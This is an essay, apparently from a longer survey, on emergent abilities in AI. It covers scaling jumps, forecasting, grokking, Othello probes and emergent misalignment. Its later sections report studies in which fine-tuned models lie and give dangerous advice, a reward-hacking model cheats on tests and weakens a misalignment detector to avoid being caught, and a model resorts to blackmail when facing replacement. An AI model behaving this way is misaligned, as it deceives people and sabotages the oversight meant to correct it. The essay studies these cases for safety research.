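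This would explain many of the jumps, because Wei and colleagues' main tests all put examples in the prompt, and a model that can't use the examples will do badly on every test. They also reported that fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. But another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design.

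But Du and colleagues' results suggest that in-context learning can't fully explain the jumps. One of their reading-comprehension tests has almost the same format as MMLU, with multiple-choice questions and worked examples in the prompt. Their models improved on it from the start, so they could evidently make some use of examples, but their MMLU scores stayed at the level of guessing. Du and colleagues think the results differed because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge, while the reading test supplies an article that contains the answer. In-context learning could still explain the difference if harder tasks need more skill at using examples, but then the explanation would no longer give a simple prediction of when each ability should appear.

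### The same model, trained again

Nearly all of these graphs plot one model at each size. But training also depends on chance. A number called the *random seed* sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if developers trained the same model again with other seeds.

They first trained tiny models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually as the models were given more layers or wider ones. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at one size, so a researcher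 who trained one model per size would probably see a jump, although some seeds would produce a fairly smooth line.

Models also needed a minimum size to learn the longer sums. Those with only one layer never did, and highly successful ones first appeared at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so an ordinary scaling graph would have put the threshold too high. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring method alone didn't create them.

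Training hundreds of large models would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took existing language models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomly reset the final layers 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25% or more. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or above. But 25% is the score for guessing on MMLU. The two groups differed mostly in whether a copy had relearned to reply with one of the four answer letters, a modest ability. The experiment also doesn't show how much complete training runs of today's largest models would vary.

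In a grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two possible rules. They then tested the models on sentences where only the correct English rule worked. Most of the six-layer models got everything right, and some got everything wrong. The two groups had apparently learned different rules from the same examples.

Berti and colleagues now accept that smoother measures remove some of the jumps, while others remain, for instance as differences between seeds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still introduces emergent abilities with Wei's definition, then gives the mirage objection.

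### Forecasting a jump before it happens

A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may not have helped anyone predict later scores. Wei and colleagues describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters, which led its developers to suggest that the model's basic design might be responsible. Google then trained PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance, so a different basic design wasn't needed.

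Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast the moment when models would start to beat chance, using only models that hadn't yet done so. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a weaker stage of pre-training, and that more fine-tuning examples make it appear earlier still. They described each curve with a simple formula:

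score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's pre-training loss, *B* is roughly the score for guessing, *A* is the rate of improvement, and *E* is the loss at which improvement starts. They then modelled how *E* changes with *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples, as *E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*, and estimated *k*, α and *C* from the fine-tuned models. To predict when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the small number of examples in a normal prompt.

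They fitted this to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. Even an error that small can matter, because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in model size. In a separate forecast for a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues estimated that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. Nobody has trained that model, so the forecast remains unchecked.

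Their method could forecast success on MMLU and the maths problems for models trained with about four times as much computation, but only about twice as much for the other two benchmarks. They admit that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecasts for tasks on which models already beat chance. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter version used about thirteen times as much training computation as its 13-billion version, so even a fourfold forecast from the smaller model wouldn't have reached the larger one.

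Those experiments used models that are very weak by current standards, and researchers have more methods now. Berti and colleagues list several in their updated survey. PassUntil lets a model retry a task until it succeeds, which makes very low success rates measurable. FLP predicts loss from the amount of computation, then performance from loss. Other methods use easier substitute tasks or monitor changes inside a model during training. Berti and colleagues caution that the link between loss and performance can break down completely when the test material differs from the training data. That is a serious limit for safety work, which often concerns unusual situations.

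### What the answers mean for dangerous abilities

Whether a curve is abrupt depends heavily on the marking, especially for long answers, but the marking doesn't account for every threshold. Harsh marking can still be relevant when testing for dangerous abilities. Suppose an attack on a computer system has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. By the arithmetic in the table, a model that improves from 80% to 99% on each step goes from succeeding about one time in nine to nine times in ten. Testers who score only finished attacks will be surprised by this jump, which they could have seen coming by scoring each step. A score of zero isn't very reassuring either, because an attack that works one time in a thousand has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries.

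The evidence suggests that new skills are harder to predict than the mirage argument implies. With suitable measures, people can often forecast how a skill will improve once models have some of it. Forecasting when models will first do something that all current ones fail at is much harder, and it matters most for new dangers. Snell and colleagues say that their method may also work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. A sensible precaution is to test a model during training, at intervals no longer than the available forecasts can reach, instead of waiting until it is finished. Zhao and colleagues' results also show that one small model's failure doesn't mean models of that size are safe, because another training run might succeed.

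None of this shows whether anything inside a network has reorganised. A network could gradually replace stored answers with a general method while its score rose smoothly, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that nothing important has changed. A score could also jump because the model had learned to reply in the right format. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures and presents them as evidence of a real reorganisation. That is more persuasive than a jump on one test, but the measures include word length and vocabulary, which describe what a model writes rather than how it works. If researchers could identify the internal mechanisms a dangerous ability needs, they might be able to find them before the scores changed.

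## What would structural emergence inside a neural network look like?

A network that has memorized the answers to sums and one that calculates them can get the same test score. Testers can sometimes tell them apart by asking questions that weren't in the training data, which a network that has only memorized answers will fail. But outsiders rarely know what a large language model was trained on, and Krakauer and colleagues point out that several abilities reported as emergent later proved to be neither general nor robust. Correct answers to new questions also don't show which method the network used.

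Better evidence comes from a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a particular input. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, activations vary with the input. Someone who claims structural emergence needs to find a few quantities, calculated from the activations, that predict the output nearly as well as the full set does. Changing those quantities should also change the output in the way the shorter description implies. This second test is needed because a quantity can predict the output without affecting it. For example, a laptop's fan noise roughly indicates how hard the processor is working, but muffling the fan doesn't change the calculation.

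### Can a summary be more informative than the details?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to put a number on how good a summary is. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares descriptions of a system by their *effective information*. To calculate it, you put the system into each of its possible states equally often and record where it goes next. This gives a table with one row of probabilities for each starting state. The *entropy* of a row, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about the next state. It is zero if the next state is certain, and log₂ *n* if *n* states are equally likely. Then:

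effective information = entropy of the average row − average entropy of the rows

The first term is large when the system can end up in many different states. Subtracting the second term removes the variety due to randomness, leaving the information that the present state contains about the next one.

Suppose a system has four states. The first three move at random among themselves, and the fourth stays put.

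| Present state | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average row is 1/4 in every column, which has an entropy of 2 bits. The first three rows each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the last has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is about 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

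If we merge the first three states into one, called A, and call the fourth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The average row is 1/2 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1 bit, and neither row contains any randomness, so the effective information is 1 bit. The cruder description seems to have gained something the detailed one lacked, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. It doesn't require randomness, which matters for neural networks because their arithmetic isn't random. In a circuit of six logic gates with no randomness, merging states raises effective information from 2.43 bits to 3, because many of the detailed states lead to the same next state.

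In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that the gain is just "a normalization issue". The detailed calculation starts the system in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time, but the merged calculation starts it in A only half the time. If the merged calculation also starts in A three-quarters of the time, the average row becomes 3/4 and 1/4, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the gain disappears. Aaronson says that a summary can never score higher in a fair comparison, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged one.

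Hoel suggested in 2016 that nature might push some systems into their large-scale states in the right proportions. Aaronson answers that it might equally well push them into those states in many other proportions. A later reply, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), reports gains under many other measures and several assumptions about starting states. But it accepts Aaronson's point that overall effective information shows no gain when the starting states have their observed frequencies.

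Hoel (2025) concedes in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that the original theory needed the equal weighting. His new measure combines how reliably a cause produces its effect with how far the effect depends on that cause. In the four-state example, average reliability rises from 0.5 in the detailed description to 1 in the merged one, and it would still rise if A kept its three-quarters. However, predicting with the merged description is easier because only the group has to be right. Hoel answers that predicting something isn't the same as finding its cause. A thermostat's reading depends on the room's temperature and not on the exact arrangement of air particles, because many other arrangements would give the same reading. This is a good point about explanation, but it doesn't give the merged description any information that the detailed one lacks.

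Structural emergence doesn't require a summary to carry more information than the detailed description. With Aaronson's correction, the merged description still keeps all 0.81 bits while using two states instead of four. Merging state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 would keep only 0.08 bits. So the calculation can be used to tell a good summary from a bad one even if Aaronson is right.

This is much harder to do for a real network. There are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight, and a network's activations can take far more than eight states. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by using linear algebra to measure how much of the table is redundant. For example, three rows of the four-state table are identical, so it has only two independent patterns. But the method still requires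 a table of transitions, which nobody could write out in full for a language model.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, instead tracked a related quantity while a small network learned. Its 500 randomly connected units stayed fixed, and only a layer of ten that summarised them was trained, to help predict the next step of chaotic systems. Their score compared how well the learned summary predicted its own future with how well the individual units predicted that future. The score fell for about the first ten passes through the training data and then rose. When they scrambled the prediction targets, it fell but didn't recover, so the recovery seems to come from learning the task.

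The network's prediction error fell the whole time, so watching its performance would not have revealed the dip and recovery. But the score stayed negative throughout, and only a positive score would have established emergence by this test. Rajpal and Goodman had expected this, because the method counts information shared between units many times, and they interpret only the changes in the score. The result is decent evidence that the summary became better organised, but it doesn't show that the network passed a threshold for emergence.

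### From stored answers to a short method

An unusually clean example is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, rather suddenly starts to get new ones right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer network that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 numbers, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers.

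They found that the finished network turns each number into a position on a circle and adds by rotating. It does so with a handful of waves of different frequencies, using identities from school trigonometry such as:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, so a sum that goes past 113 wraps around to the right value. The network's performance collapsed when the researchers removed the frequencies it was using, and improved slightly when they removed the others. A few waves had therefore replaced a table of thousands of answers, and interfering with them had the effect the short description predicts.

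The wave method formed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. The test scores jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers, so using them to date the change inside the network would put it too late.

This network comfortably meets two of the conditions that Krakauer and colleagues list, compression and a new internal "alphabet". It only partly meets their condition on generalisation, because it generalises to new sums but not to different tasks. The researchers trained it to add from the start, which shows that an ability can be structurally emergent and completely intended.

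### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known candidate is a network that plays Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them over. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network has 25 million parameters and an accuracy of over 99%.

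People find legal moves by looking at the board. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so a network that tracked the board could discard the order of the moves. Researchers look for a board inside the network by training a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the contents of each square from the network's activations. Li's group found that a *linear* probe, which uses only weighted sums, distinguished black, white and empty squares poorly, and that a more complicated probe was needed.

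In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a linear probe for black and white, and no more than 37% on a network with random parameters. Earlier work with linear probes had tested for the wrong variables. Failing to find a summary is therefore rather weak evidence that a network doesn't have one.

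A probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues edited the internal board. In 1,000 test positions, they shifted the activations so that the probe would read one disc as belonging to the other player, then compared the network's leading predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.7 errors on average without the edit, because they still fitted the old board, and 0.10 with it. Li's group had already shown that such edits could work even for positions that legal play can never reach, which memorised games couldn't easily explain.

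Krakauer and colleagues call this only a possible case of emergence, partly because they think the evidence that the board causes the predictions is weak. That seems too harsh, given how closely the predictions follow edits to the board. But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty, though editing the board still changes its predictions late in the game.

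Krakauer and colleagues also mention a claim that the internal board is a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb. For example, one artificial neuron responds when a player has just moved on square A4 and B4 and C4 already have discs. It pushes the internal board towards showing discs of the opponent's colour on B4, C4 and D4. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, whereas a human player needs only one rule for flipping discs anywhere.

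This criticism is about how the network works out the board, and it could be right even if the board is a genuine summary of the game. To predict the effect of an edit, a researcher needs to know what the board shows, but not which rules of thumb produced it. But a full effective theory would also have short rules for updating the board, and a thousand rules for particular squares would be a poor substitute. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that when such a model fits only approximately, we should treat it as a partial explanation of the network's behaviour. On the evidence so far, the Othello network partly meets the compression condition.

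### Grammar that arrives during training

The Othello network had a single task, but language models learn many things at once. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied the training of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT's *attention heads* determine how much its processing of each word draws on the other words. During a short stretch of training, some heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Loss fell steeply at the same time, and scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

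The researchers then trained other copies with a penalty that discouraged this pattern, and these copies did worse on grammar. This is evidence that the pattern matters, but it is less direct than the evidence from editing the Othello board, because a penalty during training can alter many other things in the network, while an edit changes a chosen quantity in a trained network.

Krakauer and colleagues regard the study as a good candidate for emergence, and compare the new structure with a flock, which a few variables can describe. They classify it under scaling, but BERT stayed the same size and only the amount of training changed. The structure also accounts for only part of what the model does. Knowing which words are related helps predict whether the model will make a verb agree with its subject, but not which verb it will choose.

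They sound more confident about unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type of network used mostly for images. As these networks grow, their error on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the overall statistical pattern of the learned features changed qualitatively at the peak in error. This suggests that the network reorganised, but it doesn't show which summary variables would predict the network's behaviour.

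### How far do the tests reach in large models?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello test to larger models, training seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models' internal board features were very similar. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one small network. But the task was still Othello, so the result shows little about what large models do with ordinary text.

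*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answered particular prompts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used an internal representation of Texas to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so for that prompt one internal variable both predicted and controlled the answer.

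They also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, apparently by looking up the sum of 6 and 9. This method still relies on lookup, but there are only 100 pairs of final digits, so it needs far less storage than a table of every possible sum. It also differs from the method of carrying digits that children learn at school. A large model's abilities may often be mixtures like this. If so, we will have to ask how much of an ability a short description covers, rather than whether the ability is structurally emergent.

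The same researchers were struck by how complicated the model was even in simple cases. Krakauer and colleagues quote their remark that its mechanisms can apparently "only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If that is true in general, it is evidence against structural emergence in the model as a whole, because a description that large isn't a summary. But the complexity could also reflect the limits of present methods. Linear probes for black and white discs made the Othello network look more complicated than it was, and nobody knows how much of Claude's apparent complexity would disappear with a better choice of variables.

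The main reason to be careful about carrying results over from small models to large ones is that researchers knew roughly what to look for in the small models and could tell when they had found it. Those who study clock arithmetic know the right answer to every sum and plenty of mathematics that might produce it. Those who study Othello can check every square of the model's internal board against a real one. These small models also have one narrow task, which may reward a tidy method more than the mixture of facts, styles and skills in ordinary text does.

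Blackmail has no equivalent of the Othello board, so a researcher would have to guess which variables matter. They might guess that in Claude Opus 4 these included how strongly the model's activations represented the threat of replacement, or the belief that the scenario was real. To test this, they would measure those quantities across many scenarios, including ones with no affair and no shutdown, and use them to predict when the model would turn to blackmail. They would then have to alter each quantity without changing the prompt, and see whether the rate of blackmail changed by the predicted amount.

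## Does "emergent" mean that nobody trained the system to do it?

Most people who call a behaviour emergent haven't looked inside the network. Often they mean only that nobody trained the system to do it. Krakauer and colleagues list studies that use the word this way about numerical understanding, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning. But a model whose training text includes many legal arguments has been trained to continue them, even if nobody planned it.

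A well-known dispute over this sense began in April 2023, when CBS's *60 Minutes* showed a Google program answering questions in Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, correspondent Scott Pelley claimed the program had "adapted on its own" to a language nobody had trained it to know, and presented this as an example of "emergent properties". James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that after very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali".

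The program was PaLM, the language model behind Google's chatbot Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, while Fox News, also relying on Mitchell, reported 0.006%. Either figure refutes Pelley, because even the smaller one means 60,000 tokens of Bengali in every billion, and developers train models of this kind on hundreds of billions of tokens.

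Google's spokesman Jason Post then said that the company had never claimed to have kept Bengali out of PaLM's training. He claimed only that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali and English, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and that it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". This is much more plausible than Pelley's version, but it still needs evidence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said at an earlier demonstration that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Web text can easily include bilingual pages, so someone would have to search the training data for them before making that claim. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

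### Four things "nobody trained it" can mean

When a company says that it didn't train a model to do something, any of these may be true:

- *The training data contains nothing of the kind.* Pelley claimed this about Bengali. Someone would have to search the data to establish it, and outsiders usually can't.
- *The data contains it, but nobody noticed.* A small share of an enormous dataset is easy to overlook, and it can still be a lot of text.
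- *Training rewarded it indirectly.* ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins began this way.
- *The model generalised from something else.* On Google's account, PaLM learned to continue text in Bengali and in English, and could then translate between them.

More than one of these can apply to the same behaviour, but each needs a different fix. If overlooked text is responsible, a developer can remove the text and train again, and if a reward is responsible, the developer can change the scoring. Generalisation is harder to deal with because the behaviour may not appear in any training example, and the remedy depends on what the model learned from the examples it had. Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to exploit security flaws leaves open which of the four applies.

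### Bad code and bad character

The most thoroughly studied case of generalisation is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident and reported in 2025. A model is *misaligned* when it acts against the values its developers tried to give it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

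Betley and colleagues also ran two control experiments. In one, they trained models to answer the same requests with secure code. In the other, they trained models to give the same flawed code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set of models became broadly misaligned, so learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the wider problem. The researchers suggested that the difference lay in what the answers implied about the assistant, since only a malicious assistant would insert flaws into users' code without telling them.

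Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had committed to in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spreads. *Nature* published the researchers' work in 2026 under a title that omits the word "emergent", *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

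Training on material other than flawed code can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a stronger effect from incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects than from flawed code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports some misalignment even from harmless material, after a model was trained to express unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

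The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

The control with the security class has held up less well. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, but when they phrased the questions like the classroom requests in the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found that the classroom version led to slightly more misaligned answers than the unexplained flaws did. The stated purpose of the code seems to matter, but how much depends on the model and the test.

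### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the thousand whose activity had risen most and altered each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest was typically active in quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models.

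They think that a model learns during pre-training to continue text by many kinds of character, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the origin of similar features. The closest matches were stories about villains and domination. This resembles Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, but the evidence is better because Vetter and colleagues also adjusted individual features, which made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

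Nadaf found something similar before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Across four unrelated subjects, much of the difference lay in the same small part of the model's activations. Blocking that part throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the model had no bad behavior to generalize to other subjects. More convincingly, when Nadaf added the same pattern to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

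The same internal change doesn't seem to cause every case of emergent misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different bad advice shared nearly the same *misalignment direction*, a particular pattern of change in their activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this didn't extend to insecure code. Their model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, but when they instead removed the direction identified in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

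### Does it deserve the name?

Wang and colleagues say the result surprised people because they describe the training as writing insecure code and the outcome as being generally evil, which are very different ideas. The result was also emergent in the sense that nobody trained the system to do it, since none of the coding examples recommended robbing a bank.

Li and colleagues object that the effect is ordinary generalisation and that people could have predicted it. In the models before fine-tuning, they measured how far the internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. A correlation of −1 would mean that the answers always became less evil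 as distance increased.

This is good evidence that the misbehaviour follows a pattern, but the figure makes the method look better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to twenty prompts at a time, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the result from whichever layer of each network worked best. The method also only ranks prompts by how badly a fine-tuned model will answer them. It doesn't explain the surprising part, which is why flawed code should affect conversations about money or politics at all.

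They also argue against the idea of an evil persona. A model instructed to play an evil character should be evil about everything, and on average the instructed models showed almost no relation between distance and evil answers. But the four models differed widely, and in one of them, Olmo, the relation was as strong under an evil instruction as after fine-tuning. The argument counts against a character that takes over completely, but it doesn't rule out one that appears more readily in some contexts than others.

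The name is easier to defend in the structural sense. The toxic persona feature distinguished every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined from the well-behaved ones, and changing it changed behaviour in the expected direction. The feature is therefore a good start on a shorter description that predicts and controls what a model does. However, it doesn't predict what kind of misbehaviour will appear. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice, and no single feature matched either profile.

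If Nadaf is right that the relevant structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning, then earlier training built a compact representation of a certain kind of speaker, and the insecure code made the model use it more. Structural emergence may be a fair description of how the model acquired that representation, but not of how it became misaligned. The model probably learned the representation from human writing, so this would also be a knowledge-in case. "Broad misalignment from narrow training", roughly the wording of the *Nature* title, is more useful than "emergent misalignment" because it directs attention to the training.

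The name also calls for caution because it suggests a sudden change of state. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in one model but found that abrupt changes in the fine-tuned parameters didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

All these experiments used training data that researchers had deliberately made bad. A November 2025 study by a team that included researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research came closer to how a company might cause the problem by accident. According to CyberScoop, the team took a pre-trained model and taught it to pass programming tests without solving the problems. This is *reward hacking*, a form of *specification gaming*, which means meeting an objective as written but in a way its designers did not intend.

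According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the tests came from real training tasks for Claude, and the researchers had supplied information about how to cheat. When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on every measure of misalignment, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. The Decoder reports that the model also produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught.

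This case combines two of the four situations. Training directly rewarded the cheating, because the tests gave full marks for it, and the model generalised from cheating to sabotage. A developer could truthfully say that nobody had trained the model to sabotage anything, and still be responsible for the reward that led to the sabotage.

### How the explanation changed the remedy

The obvious remedy for a badly behaved model is more training in good behaviour, but the evidence on how quickly this works is mixed. After Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues also saw a quick recovery, after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery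 largely disappeared.

In the reward-hacking study, RLHF made the model behave well in ordinary chat but left it misaligned when it was programming. Preventing every form of cheating would also have been technically difficult. So the researchers left the cheating in the training and told the model in its instructions that reward hacking was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the wider misalignment. According to the headline of The Decoder's article, strict instructions against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

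This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Tan and colleagues, who proposed the name, illustrate it with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. If every training example includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the researchers remove that instruction after training, the model mostly answers in English but often still uses capitals. They think the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to change how the model speaks in general.

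The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code. When tested without that line, the models still wrote insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. A more specific instruction saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error didn't help. This also explains why the request for classroom examples had worked in the original experiment, since that request gave an innocent reason for the flaws. The idea for the remedy therefore came at least as much from that control as from the discovery of persona features.

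Misalignment seems to come from what the training examples imply about the assistant, so the natural remedy is to change what they imply. Someone who thought it had simply emerged might instead try to suppress each bad behaviour as it appeared, or forbid cheating more firmly. The internal evidence can also give early warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but their behavioural tests detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

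Those tests may have missed some misalignment, because Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies leave it in place under particular conditions. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python code. After the model had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the same instruction still produced misaligned answers, though only 0.41% of the time.

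Inoculation has this weakness too. Models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" line gave misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues told them "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. In a separate study, Anthropic found that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the benefit of inoculation. Inoculation still reduces misalignment overall, so it is worth using, but a developer who tests only with ordinary questions may overestimate how well it worked.

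The safest response is to test a model with prompts that resemble each part of its training, including parts that seem irrelevant to safety. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

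## What is being claimed when an AI system is called autonomous?

An Anthropic team leader called Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous", which could mean that the model works for hours without help, or that it finds its own way of doing what people ask. It could also mean that the model chooses its own goals, which would be much more alarming. People also call a system autonomous when it is allowed to act without asking anyone. Sometimes they use the word to suggest that the system, rather than its owner, should be held responsible for the result. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

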